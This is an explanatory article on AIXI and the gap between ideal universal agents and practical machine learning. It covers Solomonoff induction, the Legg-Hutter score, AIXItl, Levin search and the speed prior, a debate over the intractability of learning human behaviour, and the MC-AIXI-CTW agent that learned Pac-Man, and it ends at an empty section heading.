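# The gap between ideal general optimisers and present-day machine learning

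## The ideal general optimiser and what counts as narrow

A general optimiser is an agent that picks actions to gain as much reward as possible in whatever environment it is placed. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter gave the idea its best-known mathematical form, an agent called AIXI, which can be defined in one line but cannot be run on any computer. A narrow system performs well only on the limited range of tasks it was built or trained for. The usual example is IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue. If the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reworked it.

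Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, explains why it is useful to define an agent that nobody can run. With unlimited computing power, perfect chess would be trivial, because a machine could search every possible game. Driving a car or surviving in nature would still not be trivial, because nobody has written down exactly what the problem is. AIXI is a proposed statement of that problem.

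### Actions, observations and rewards

The definition starts from a loop in which the agent sends an action to its environment, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every possible history of the interaction. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each possible observation and reward, which may depend on everything that has happened since the start.

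*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates the loop of action, observation and reward with a game. A player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins both coins for a correct guess and nothing for a wrong one. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation and the winnings are the reward. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are heavily biased, a player who keeps count will notice and change the guess.

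Legg and Hutter use a reward signal to give the agent its goal. They considered building a goal into the agent, but that would limit each agent to one goal. Explaining the goal in words would require an agent that already understood language. With a reward signal, the agent always maximises reward, and the environment determines what earns it. Animal trainers do the same when they decide which trick earns a dog a treat.

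### Programs as hypotheses

AIXI does not know which environment it is in, so it treats every computer program as a hypothesis about the environment, with the agent's actions as input and observations and rewards as output. The programs run on a universal Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that can run any program. Before any data arrive, AIXI gives the programs weights, which are called a prior. A program of length L bits gets the weight 2^-L, the chance that L tosses of a fair coin would spell it out, so each extra bit halves the weight.

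This prior is a precise version of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Legg and Hutter take the series 2, 4, 6, 8 from an intelligence test. Almost everyone continues it with 10, using the rule 2k. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6, 8, but then gives 58. Both rules fit the four given numbers equally well, but the first is much shorter to write.

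The general measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A long random string has high complexity because any program that prints it must be about as long as the string itself. Complexity depends on the choice of universal machine, but only by up to a constant, the length of a fixed translator program that lets one machine imitate another.

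The agent learns from data by eliminating every program whose output contradicts the history. The remaining programs keep their original weights. Noisy environments need no special treatment, because a mixture of deterministic programs can represent them.

When the scheme is used only for prediction, it is called Solomonoff induction, after Ray Solomonoff, who developed it around 1960. It predicts the next symbol by adding up the weights of the surviving programs that output each candidate and comparing the totals.

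Suppose that only two programs fit the weather record so far, one 5 bits long and the other 12. (In reality, infinitely many would fit, but two are enough to show the arithmetic.) Their weights are 1/32 and 1/4,096, a ratio of 128 to 1. The short program predicts sun tomorrow and the long one predicts rain, so the probability of sun is 128/129, or about 99.2%.

An agent can use those weights to choose between two actions. Hutter's course slides, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of choosing between an umbrella and sunglasses. The umbrella has a loss of 0.1 in sun and 0.3 in rain, while sunglasses have a loss of 0 in sun and 1 in rain. With weights of 128 to 1 in favour of sun, the expected loss is about 0.10 for the umbrella and 0.01 for the sunglasses, so the agent takes the sunglasses. The umbrella is better once the probability of rain exceeds one in eight. If the rainy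 program had been 7 bits long instead of 12, the weights would have been 4 to 1, the probability of rain would have been 20%, and the agent would have taken the umbrella.

### How few errors the predictor makes

Solomonoff induction has a strong guarantee on its total prediction error. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) gives the bound for an infinite sequence of bits that has a k-bit description. If the error at each step is the probability the predictor gave to the wrong bit, the errors sum to at most k ln 2, plus a term that grows only with the logarithm of k. Since ln 2 is about 0.69, the total error for a sequence with a 1,000-bit description is at most roughly 700, however many bits are predicted.

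The proof uses the fact that the correct program is among the hypotheses, so the predictor gives the whole sequence a probability of at least about 2^-k. This probability is the product of the probabilities p that the predictor gave to each correct bit in turn. Every doubtful prediction shrinks the product, so the lower bound limits the total doubt. Taking logarithms, the sum of −ln p over all steps is at most about k ln 2. The error at each step, 1 − p, is never larger than −ln p, so the errors also sum to at most about k ln 2.

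A similar theorem covers random sequences. If a k-bit program computes the true probabilities, the expected sum of squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities is at most about 0.35k.

Both bounds assume that a short program accounts for everything the predictor sees, which is rarely true in practice. Bauwens and Kuznetsov give the example of telling black-and-white films from colour ones. The rule is simple, but a program that generated realistic films would be enormous, and the bound for random sequences counts both. They also studied sequences in which every second bit copies the one before and the other bits can be anything. The predictor's error on the copied bits still goes to zero, as earlier work had found, so it eventually learns the pattern. But they proved that the error can shrink too slowly for the sum to be finite.

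### From prediction to planning

Carrying an umbrella does not change the weather. Most actions do change what happens next, and then the agent has to look ahead. AIXI does so by planning over all the programs that still fit. In the notation of Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, its action in cycle k is:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

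The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

- q is a program, ℓ(q) is its length in bits, and 2^-ℓ(q) is its weight.
- U is the universal Turing machine. The condition under the last sum admits only programs that, given the actions a₁ to a_m, output exactly the observations and rewards o₁r₁ to o_m r_m. The part of that string up to the present is what really happened, so programs that contradict it drop out.
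- k is the present cycle and m is the last cycle of the agent's life.
- r_k + … + r_m is the total reward from now until the end.
- Each sum over o and r averages over what the environment might return, and each max picks the best action at that point. They alternate because the agent will see each response before it has to act again.
- arg max returns the best action itself, where max would return its value.

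The same two weights show what looking ahead adds. An agent has two buttons and has pressed only the left one, which gave a reward of 1 every time. A 5-bit program and a 12-bit program both fit this history, and both predict that the left button will keep giving 1. The 5-bit program predicts a reward of 0 from the right button, while the 12-bit program predicts 3.

With one cycle left, the expected reward is 1 for the left button and 3/129, about 0.02, for the right, so AIXI presses left. With 100 cycles left, pressing left throughout earns 100. Pressing right once would reveal which program is correct. If it is the short one, the agent returns to the left button and finishes with 99. If it is the long one, the agent keeps pressing right and finishes with 300. With the short program weighted 128 to 1 over the long one, the average is 100.6, so AIXI presses right. The two options break even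 at 64 cycles.

AIXI's formula has no separate term for exploration. The agent tries the unlikely button because, with a long enough future, the information is worth losing one reward. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) points out that this differs from giving an agent a bonus for novelty, because AIXI explores only where it expects the knowledge to lead to more reward, and stops once it is sure enough.

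### In what sense AIXI is optimal

AIXI earns the highest expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the prior, because it is defined to maximise that average. No agent, including AIXI, could do best in every environment.

Hutter's 2003 paper gives an example he calls heaven and hell, in which there are two possible environments. In one, taking action 0 first leads to a reward of 1 in every later cycle, and taking action 1 first leads to a reward of 0 in every later cycle. In the other, the actions are swapped. Whatever an agent does first, one of the two environments will give it no reward from then on, and nothing it learns afterwards can change that.

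A second example from the same paper shows how much harder acting is than predicting, even without traps. One answer out of N is correct, and the environment returns only "right" or "wrong". No policy can do better than trying the answers in some order, so any policy fails N − 1 times in the worst case. If the answer takes 20 bits to specify, that is about a million failures. For a sequence with a 20-bit description, the main term of the prediction bound is only 14, because a predictor sees the correct symbol after every guess, while the agent in this example learns only that one guess was wrong. Hutter concludes that no useful bound on an agent's errors can depend on the environment's complexity alone.

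If some policy achieves the best long-run average reward in every environment of a restricted class, then an AIXI-style agent built over that class does too. Such classes include repeated games and slot-machine problems, where a bad early choice does no permanent damage.

An agent is not guaranteed to succeed in every computable environment, even in the long run. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, cite a 2011 proof by Tor Lattimore and Hutter that covers every deterministic policy, including AIXI. For any such policy and any margin below a quarter on a scale from 0 to 1, there is a computable environment in which the policy never settles within that margin of the best attainable value. In the two-button example, even if the right button gives a reward of 3, AIXI never presses it when fewer than 64 cycles remain, so it never finds out. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive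 Intelligence* (2025), an unfortunate prior can have the same effect over an unlimited lifetime, and added exploration is a remedy. One such method is Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its weight and acts for a while as if it were true.

Kim and Lee constructed an agent that takes a random action at a small fixed rate. They proved that it comes within any chosen margin of the best value in the long run, if its hypotheses include a correct account of the returns its own behaviour produces. The theorem compares the agent with the best that anyone could still do from its present position, so an agent that has already trapped itself in a state where every option is bad can still meet the standard. This makes the guarantee much weaker than it sounds for a machine that can do lasting damage.

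### A score for generality

The average that AIXI maximises can also serve as a score for any other agent. Legg and Hutter describe intelligence informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and their formula follows the phrase closely:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, and V is the agent's expected total reward in it. The result, Υ, is now usually called the Legg-Hutter score. AIXI has the highest possible score, but this is not independent evidence in its favour, because the score was developed from AIXI's equations.

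The score is good at ranking very different agents. Deep Blue has a very high V in chess but a low one almost everywhere else, and chess carries little weight because its rules take many bits to state. Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue with a simple learner that keeps a table of which action brought the most reward after each observation. It takes the action with the best record 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. This learner would be very bad at chess, but it scores higher than Deep Blue because it picks up simple regularities in a great many environments.

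The table learner is easy to improve in small steps. If its table covers the last two cycles instead of one, it can learn to alternate between two actions when doing so earns more reward. If it also adds up the next two expected rewards, it can handle a playground slide, where resting at the bottom gives a small reward, climbing gives none and sliding down gives a much larger one. Each change raises the score, but there is no point at which a narrow agent becomes a general one, because "narrow" and "general" are matters of degree, like "short" and "tall".

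The score has two serious weaknesses. Nobody can calculate it, since no program computes Kolmogorov complexity, so people can only approximate it with samples of tasks. The weighting is also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor as a basis for defining intelligence. This objection also matters in practice, because the environments that count most have the shortest programs, and these need not be the ones people care about.

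Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, grant that one could restrict the set of tasks to those of human interest, although AIXI would lose many of its guarantees under a hard restriction. They add that real systems may have jagged profiles, far above human level on one task and below it on another. Describing the range of environments an existing system can handle, and how sharply its performance falls outside that range, is therefore more informative than calling it "narrow" or "general".

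### Comparing a learner with a trained model

AIXI starts with only a prior. In his 2012 overview, Hutter imagines it controlling a humanoid robot and remarks that, without a teacher to guide it at first, it would run out of battery. A large language model, by contrast, has already been trained on a vast amount of text when people start using it. It would easily outscore a newly started AIXI on the same exam, but that result would not show which of them is the better learner.

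Genewein and colleagues describe two fair comparisons. One compares AIXI with a training method, meaning the network's architecture together with the algorithm that trains it. Both start from nothing and are measured by their average reward over a whole lifetime, including the early period when they perform poorly. The other compares AIXI with the finished model, but only after AIXI has seen the same training data. Even then, a specialised method may do better on a particular set of benchmarks, but AIXI must eventually do better as the set of tasks grows broader. This last claim follows from AIXI's definition, not from experiment, since there is no AIXI to test.

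The distinction between a training method and the networks it produces also matters without reference to the ideal optimiser. If a method can master any of a hundred games but produces a separate network for each, able to play only that game, then the method is fairly general and each network is narrow. People who disagree about whether "the system" is general can't resolve the argument until they agree on whether they mean the method or the networks.

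### What a builder must supply

The formula assumes several things that an engineer has to supply, most obviously computation. AIXI is incomputable, and planning would be infeasible even if the weights were known. With two actions and two possible responses per cycle, there are about 10³⁰ different futures over just 50 cycles.

The builder also needs a prior. In the theory this means choosing a universal machine, and *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) warns that a bad enough choice makes the error bound arbitrarily large. AIXI's own prior covers only computable environments, so it leaves out any world that contains AIXI itself.

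There must also be a predictor, which turns a history into probabilities without running every program, and a planner, which turns those probabilities into actions. Someone has to decide how far ahead the planner looks, a choice that Hutter calls the only significant arbitrariness in the model. The planner need not be a separate part. Kim and Lee's agent predicts the total future reward of each action directly, without simulating its environment, and usually takes the action with the highest prediction.

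AIXI's exact planning leads it to explore, as in the two-button example. An approximate planner that looks only a few steps ahead will miss most of the value of information, so its builder has to add exploration another way and accept the losses from experimenting.

Last, the builder must supply a reward. AIXI receives its reward from outside, and its definition doesn't specify where that reward comes from. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) generalises the agent to pursue a utility function over whole histories instead, provided the function is continuous, which ensures that a best policy exists. Somebody still has to write the function, which takes one line for chess but is a large part of the problem for driving a car.

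## AIXItl: the ideal restricted to short, fast programs

AIXItl is a version of AIXI that could run on a real computer, given enough time and memory. It considers only programs at most l bits long that choose each action within t steps. Hutter's first report on AIXI, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), included a time-bounded agent of this kind. AIXItl keeps much of AIXI's generality, but its running time doubles with every bit added to l, so it could handle toy problems at best.

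### Why AIXI cannot run

AIXI's weights depend on which programs reproduce the history so far. A program that has run for a year without completing its output may complete it tomorrow or never. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs eventually finish, a question known as the halting problem.

A computer can still approximate the weights. It runs all programs in turn, a few steps at a time, and adds 2^-L to a total whenever a program of length L reproduces the history. The total never falls, and it gets arbitrarily close to the true value. But a short program that is still running could add a large amount, so nobody can tell how close the total is. Solomonoff induction divides one such total by another to make a prediction. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes such predictions as limit computable, which means that a program can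 keep printing answers that settle on the right one, but gives no signal when they have settled.

Leike and Hutter also proved that AIXI is incomputable for every choice of universal machine. Suppose a program computed AIXI's actions. Someone could then write an environment that contains a copy of that program. It gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what the program would do, and a reward of 1 in every later cycle once the agent does anything else. This environment is computable, so AIXI gives it some weight w above zero. As AIXI keeps receiving rewards of 0, it comes to expect almost no reward from continuing, but the expected value of deviating is always at least w on a scale from 0 to 1. AIXI would therefore have to deviate from its own actions, which is a contradiction.

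Choosing exactly the best action can be harder still, because of ties. Suppose the estimated values of two actions both approach 0.6. Which estimate is higher may keep changing forever, and no amount of computation will confirm that the two values are equal. Hutter's 2003 claim that a computer could approach AIXI's exact action holds only if there is no tie. Leike and Hutter constructed environments in which no limit computation can find the optimal action when a fixed rule decides ties.

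They found a second obstacle in the original definition of AIXI for an unlimited lifetime. Some programs stop producing output, as if the world had ended, and the definition ignored all rewards in those futures. An agent would therefore choose a tiny reward in a world that continues over a reward of 1 just before the world ends, even if no further reward followed the tiny one. For some universal machines, no algorithm can converge on even a nearly optimal agent under this definition.

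Both problems are solved if the agent counts every reward it receives and accepts any action whose value is within a small margin of the best. Its choices then become limit computable, and the margin can shrink over time. This is the closest agent to AIXI that an ordinary computer can approach, but its user would never know when the current answer was good enough to act on.

### How AIXItl chooses an action

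Hutter considered the obvious way to make AIXI computable, which is to keep its formula and drop every environment program that is longer than l bits or too slow. He found this unsatisfactory because the agent would still have to search every possible future. In chess, it would need 2^l times as long as a brute-force player to play at least as well, and a brute-force player with a reasonable time limit is very weak.

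AIXItl instead searches for whole agents. Each candidate is a program that may use any method to choose actions and may store its work from one cycle to the next. With each action, it outputs a rating, which is an estimate of its total future reward.

A program that rated itself at one million in every cycle would win every comparison. Hutter therefore admits a program only if there is a mathematical proof that its ratings never exceed its true expected reward under AIXI's weights. That expected reward is incomputable, but one can prove lower bounds on it. For example, a program can run AIXI's calculation for a fixed number of steps and report the value found so far. With no negative rewards, continuing the calculation cannot lower this value.

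The procedure is as follows:

1. Write out every string of a chosen length l_P and check whether it is a valid proof that some program never overrates itself. Collect the programs that pass.
2. Discard every program longer than l bits.
3. Run all the remaining programs on the history so far. If a program has not answered after t steps, stop it and set its rating to 0.
4. Take the action proposed by the program with the highest rating.
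5. Receive the next observation and reward, and return to step 3.

Hutter calls this a "best vote" because the action with the highest single rating wins, no matter how many programs favour another. Suppose one program proposes the left button with a rating of 40, and another proposes the right button with a rating of 55. A third program, the best player of all, proposes left but cannot prove any rating above 0. AIXItl presses the right button because 55 is the highest rating.

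Under Hutter's optimality theorem, AIXItl's rating after any history is at least as high as that of any program that is at most l bits long, answers within t steps and has a proof of its ratings that fits in l_P bits. This follows almost immediately from the construction, since AIXItl runs all of these programs and takes the highest rating.

The theorem compares ratings, which may be much lower than the rewards a program would actually earn. AIXItl would never use a neural network that plays superb chess but has no proven estimate of its rewards. AIXItl may also switch programs between cycles, even in the middle of a game, and Hutter points out that continuing another player's strategy is usually very difficult.

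### What the search costs

Each action takes about t × 2^l steps, because there are about 2^l programs and each may run for t steps. A computer that could run 10¹⁸ programs a second, each for its full t steps, would take about a second per action with l = 60, two weeks with l = 80, and about 40,000 years with l = 100.

One hundred bits is 12.5 bytes, barely enough to store the word "intelligence" as ordinary text. A one-kilobyte program is tiny by modern standards, but there are about 10^2,408 strings of that length.

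The search for proofs happens only once, but it takes far longer, because a proof about a program is normally much longer than the program. Even if l_P is only 200 bits, there are 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ strings to check, which would take about 5 × 10³⁴ years at 10¹⁸ strings a second. In 2002, Hutter published a way to avoid the factor of 2^l, but it has an even larger one-off overhead.

These computation times are so long because AIXI is defined in terms of how much data an agent needs, with no limit on how long it computes. Hutter's example is RSA, an encryption method that relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime factors of a large number. A short program can find the factors from the public key by trying every possibility, so AIXI has almost nothing to learn. But that program is far too slow for AIXItl, and Hutter says no practical set-up time would be enough to find the factors.

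Hutter still considered the result progress, since it reduced the problem of AI to questions about computation. He expected that removing the factor of 2^l without losing generality would be very difficult. He also suggested that evolution might have stored information in human genes that no short program could recover in a reasonable time. If so, the useful programs are long, and a search limited to short programs would not find them.

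### Levin search and the speed prior

AIXItl gives every program the same amount of time. In 1973 Leonid Levin described a less wasteful method, now called Levin search, for problems whose answers are quick to check. It runs all programs side by side and gives a program of L bits a fraction 2^-L of the total time. A 20-bit program gets about a millionth of the time, so if it can solve the problem in one second on its own, Levin search takes about a million seconds, or 12 days. The user does not need to know in advance which program will work or how long it will take.

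Computer scientists call Levin search optimal up to a constant factor because the factor, 2^L, does not grow with the size of the problem. The constant can still be enormous. If the shortest good program has 100 bits and takes one second to run, Levin search would need about 4 × 10²² years.

The choice of universal machine also affects running time much more than prediction. If moving to a different machine adds 100 bits to every program, the bound on Solomonoff induction's total error rises by only about 69, but Levin search becomes 1.3 × 10³⁰ times slower.

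AIXItl relies on proven ratings because there is usually no quick way to test whether an action, such as a chess move, was the best one available. Levin search needs a quick test, so it cannot replace these proofs. It suits problems like factoring, where anyone can check two proposed factors by multiplying them.

Another approach is to include running time in the prior. The speed prior, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2002, gives less weight to hypotheses that take longer to compute. In a simplified version, an L-bit program that runs for T steps gets the weight 2^(-L)/T, so doubling the running time halves the weight, as does adding one bit to the program.

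The speed prior can reverse a prediction. In the earlier weather example, the short program predicting sun outweighed the longer one predicting rain by 128 to 1. If the short program takes 1,000 times as many steps, the speed prior favours rain by about 8 to 1.

Giving slow programs less weight also makes prediction computable. In the simplified version, all the programs that need more than a million steps have a combined weight of at most one millionth, so a computer can ignore them with a known limit on the error. But as the history grows, the combined weight of the programs that still fit it shrinks, and the computer has to include ever slower programs to keep the relative error small. The time required can grow exponentially with the length of the history.

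The speed prior also assumes that the data came from a process that takes little compute. This is not always reasonable. Hutter mentions the chemistry of biological molecules as an environment that is difficult to calculate.

### The claim that human-like intelligence is intractable to learn

All these computational demands belong to particular methods, and a cleverer method might avoid them. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a much stronger claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They say they have proved that learning human-like intelligence from data is intractable, meaning that the resources required grow too fast for any method to handle realistic cases.

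They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect records of human behaviour. Each record pairs a situation, written as n bits, with something a person might do in it. Dr. Ingenia may use any learning method. The method needs only a reasonable chance of producing a program, no longer than K bits, that picks human-like behaviour slightly more often than random guessing would. "Reasonable" and "slightly" here mean at least 1/n^d for some fixed d, so the chance of success and the margin over guessing may both shrink as situations get longer, but not exponentially.

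The proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Here each sample pairs a string of bits with a single bit, and one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program always predicts the single bit correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. Van Rooij and colleagues rely on a 2022 proof by Shuichi Hirahara that telling these two cases apart is intractable. (Like most results of this kind, it depends on widely believed but unproven assumptions, such as P ≠ NP.)

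Suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. Someone could run it on samples from Perfect-vs-Chance and test the resulting program on fresh samples. A score above chance would indicate that a perfect program exists, and a score at chance would indicate that none does. This would quickly solve an intractable problem, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no such method exists. They extend the conclusion to single abilities such as language and perception, and describe present AI systems as "decoys" that fail to capture human behaviour even approximately.

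Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a serious gap in this argument. Dr. Ingenia's method only has to work on human behaviour, but the proof runs it on samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which need not resemble human behaviour, so a method could learn human behaviour well and fail on those samples without contradiction. The proof does show that no fast method can learn every pattern that a short, fast program can produce. But as Guerzhoy notes, researchers already knew that some easily computed functions are impractical to learn.

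The same proof would work if photographs and labels replaced situations and behaviours. It would then show that no machine can learn to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, although neural networks can do this. It would even rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones.

Van Rooij and colleagues argue that their result is a lower bound on the real difficulty, because they gave Dr. Ingenia perfect data and a very low target. But they also made the task harder by requiring success on arbitrary data, so the bound does not follow.

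Guerzhoy's objection defeats the proof, but it does not show that human behaviour is easy to learn, and he does not claim that it does. Repairing the proof would require a mathematical description of human behaviour and a demonstration that this behaviour contains patterns that are hard to learn. People can carry out complicated algorithms, such as encrypting a message with a secret key, and no learner could predict the encrypted text without the key, but Guerzhoy does not regard this as an interesting failure. The task might become much easier if the data included the person's working on paper.

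A later paper, Guerzhoy's *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), adds an argument from evolution. If producing creatures that use language were intractable for any physical process, their appearance on Earth would have been an exponentially unlikely accident, unless P = NP. This argument is weaker than his first objection, because evolution is a different task from learning from records of behaviour. Evolution also ran for billions of years across a planet full of organisms.

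### What worst-case hardness implies

A worst-case result shows that every fast method fails on some cases, but those may not be the cases people care about. Guerzhoy compares this with SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions on true-or-false variables can all hold at once. Nobody knows a fast method for SAT in general, but one exists when each condition involves only two variables.

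Encryption is a counterexample to the claim in the online essay *10 quick takes about AGI* that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI. A secure cipher can turn a short secret key into a long stream of bits that looks random to any fast program. If the cipher and the key together take 2,000 bits to describe, Solomonoff induction's total error on the stream is at most roughly 1,400, however long the stream is. A fast predictor without the key would keep getting about half the bits wrong. As long as secure ciphers exist, there will be environments in which no practical machine comes close to the ideal.

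Such environments may matter little for most practical purposes. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a blog post from June of that year, observes that AI and other advances have brought most of the benefits people would expect if P equalled NP, while cryptographic codes remain unbroken. (P = NP would mean that every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve.)

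A learning method can be fast if its builder designs it to favour some patterns at the expense of others. Guerzhoy's example is the convolutional network, a type of neural network whose structure suits natural images well. Nobody has proved or disproved that a comparable design exists for human behaviour as a whole.

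## MC-AIXI-CTW: a working approximation that learned Pac-Man

MC-AIXI-CTW is a version of AIXI that runs on an ordinary workstation. It is fast because it considers only environments in which the most recent bits of the history are enough to predict what comes next. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2011), Veness, Ng and colleagues tested it on eight small games and puzzles and on a version of Pac-Man. The agent was not given the rules, but it reached optimal or nearly optimal play on the eight small ones and learned to play Pac-Man reasonably well.

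The agent keeps the structure of AIXI's formula. It replaces the sum over all programs with context-tree weighting, and the search through every possible future with Monte Carlo tree search.

### Trees in place of programs

A prediction suffix tree predicts the next bit of a sequence from the most recent bits. In one small tree from the paper, the probability that the next bit is 1 is 0.1 if the last bit was 1, 0.3 if the last two bits were 1 and then 0, and 0.5 if they were both 0. After the sequence 1110, the probability is therefore 0.3.

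The agent has to learn both the probabilities and the shape of the tree. It learns the probabilities by counting. If *a* zeros and *b* ones have followed a context, it gives the next bit a probability of (*b* + ½)/(*a* + *b* + 1) of being 1. After four ones and no zeros, this is 0.9.

It treats the tree's shape the way AIXI treats programs, considering every tree up to a maximum depth and giving a tree with an n-bit description the weight 2^-n. The description uses one bit for each branching point and one for each leaf shallower than the maximum depth. The tree with three rules has two branching points and three leaves, so its weight is 1/32 if the maximum depth is three or more.

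There are 677 trees with a depth of up to 4, and 458,330 with a depth of up to 5. For a depth of 96, which the agent used in Pac-Man, the number of trees has more than 10²⁸ digits. Context-tree weighting, which Frans Willems, Yuri Shtarkov and Tjalling Tjalkens published in 1995, computes the exact weighted sum over all of them with a number of operations per bit that grows only in proportion to the depth. It keeps counts for every context in one large tree and works upwards from the leaves. At each node n it calculates:

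$$P_n=\tfrac12\,P_{\text{count}}+\tfrac12\,P_{n0}\,P_{n1}$$

P_count is the probability of the bits seen in that context if the tree stops there. The product P_n0 P_n1 is their probability if the tree branches on the bit one step further back. Since the same rule applies at every node, the value at the top is the sum over all trees.

Suppose the history is a 0 followed by 10101010, and the trees can use at most the previous bit. A tree with no branches gives those eight bits a probability of about 0.001, while a tree that uses the previous bit gives them about 0.075. Both trees start with a weight of ½, so the second now has 70 times the weight of the first. Their weighted average gives a probability of 0.89 that the next bit is 1.

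### Sampling in place of exhaustive planning

Pac-Man has four actions and 65,536 possible observations, so planning exhaustively for just four moves would mean examining about 5 × 10²¹ futures, even without counting different rewards. Monte Carlo tree search examines a sample of futures and spends most of its effort on the promising ones. Each simulation has four stages:

1. Start from the present and follow the search tree built so far, choosing actions with the formula below.
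2. On reaching a future that is not yet in the search tree, add it.
3. From there to the planning horizon, choose actions at random. Draw the observations and rewards from the context trees' predictions.
4. Add up the rewards and update the average at every point along the path.

In the first stage, the search picks the action a with the highest value of:

$$\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m(\beta-\alpha)}+C\sqrt{\frac{\log T(h)}{T(ha)}}$$

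Here h is the history at that point and V̂ is the average total reward that followed the action in earlier simulations. The denominator rescales this average, using the number of remaining steps m and the range of possible rewards, α to β. T counts visits, and C sets how much the search favours rarely tried actions. With C = 1, after 500 visits an action tried 400 times gets a bonus of 0.12, while one tried ten times gets 0.79.

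With enough simulations, the estimates converge on the result of exhaustive planning. The random moves in the third stage are a crude way to judge a position, and AlphaZero later replaced them with learned values.

### One cycle of Pac-Man

The Pac-Man maze measures 17 by 17 squares and contains four ghosts, and the agent cannot see the map. In each cycle it receives 16 bits of observation:

- four bits show which neighbouring squares are walls;
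- four show in which directions a ghost is visible;
- four show in which directions food is visible;
- three show whether there is food within two, three or four squares;
- one shows whether a power pill is active.

The agent loses 1 point for each move, 10 for hitting a wall and 50 if a ghost catches it. It gains 10 points for each food pellet and 100 for clearing the maze.

In each cycle, the agent first runs 500 simulations, each four moves long. It then takes the action with the highest estimated value, or sometimes a random one. The environment returns a 16-bit observation and an 8-bit reward. The agent has a separate context tree for each of these 24 bits, and it updates them all before starting the next cycle. The work per cycle does not grow as the history gets longer.

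During a simulation, the agent also updates its trees with the imagined responses, then reverses the updates afterwards. In principle this lets it plan experiments as AIXI does, but experiments rarely increase reward within the four moves it looks ahead, so it explores mostly by acting at random. In Pac-Man, the probability of a random action starts at 99.99% and falls to 37% after 100,000 cycles and 8% after 250,000.

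### What the agent learned

The small domains include mazes, tic-tac-toe against an opponent that moves at random, and a simple form of poker with three cards. In Tiger, the agent chooses between two doors, one of which hides a tiger and the other a pot of gold. It can give up 1 point to listen for the tiger, but what it hears is right only 85% of the time. In Extended Tiger, it must also stand up before it can open a door, and it can hear the tiger only while seated.

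The table shows the experience and search time Veness and colleagues needed for optimal or nearly optimal play, and the resulting average reward per cycle. The last column gives the reward with a simpler planner, which tries each possible first action and then simulates random moves without building a search tree.

| Domain | Cycles of experience | Search time per decision | Average reward | Reward with simpler planner |
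|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 0.1 s | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 0.5 s | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 s | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 12.6 s | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 0.3 s | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 4.1 s | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 2.5 s | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s | 0.06 | 0.06 |

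The simpler planner did about as well on six of the eight domains. On these problems, learning to predict accurately mattered more than planning several steps ahead. Extended Tiger is the clear exception, because the agent can get the gold only after taking the right sequence of actions.

The paper also compares MC-AIXI-CTW with two earlier general learners. U-Tree searches recent history for distinctions that help predict reward, and Active-LZ builds its predictions on a method from data compression. MC-AIXI-CTW matched or beat both on all eight small domains, but neither of the earlier learners was tested on Pac-Man. Active-LZ learned much more slowly. It also has to list every possible observation on each cycle, which was impractical for tic-tac-toe with its 19,683 observations. U-Tree did well on most domains but took up to two days to run 50,000 cycles.

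These scores are weaker evidence of generality than they appear, because the researchers chose the context length, planning horizon and exploration rate separately for each domain. They also measured performance after a learning phase, with exploration switched off, so the main results leave out the reward lost during learning, which counts under AIXI's own standard.

The agent's performance in Pac-Man improved with more experience and with more simulations per decision, up to the 5,000 the researchers tried. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run away from ghosts. It did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts in sight.

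The agent's short memory probably explains its trouble in corridors. Each cycle adds 26 bits to the history, including two for the action, so a 96-bit context covers fewer than four cycles. The agent could not use the direction it had moved five cycles earlier, and it planned only four moves ahead.

### When the method works

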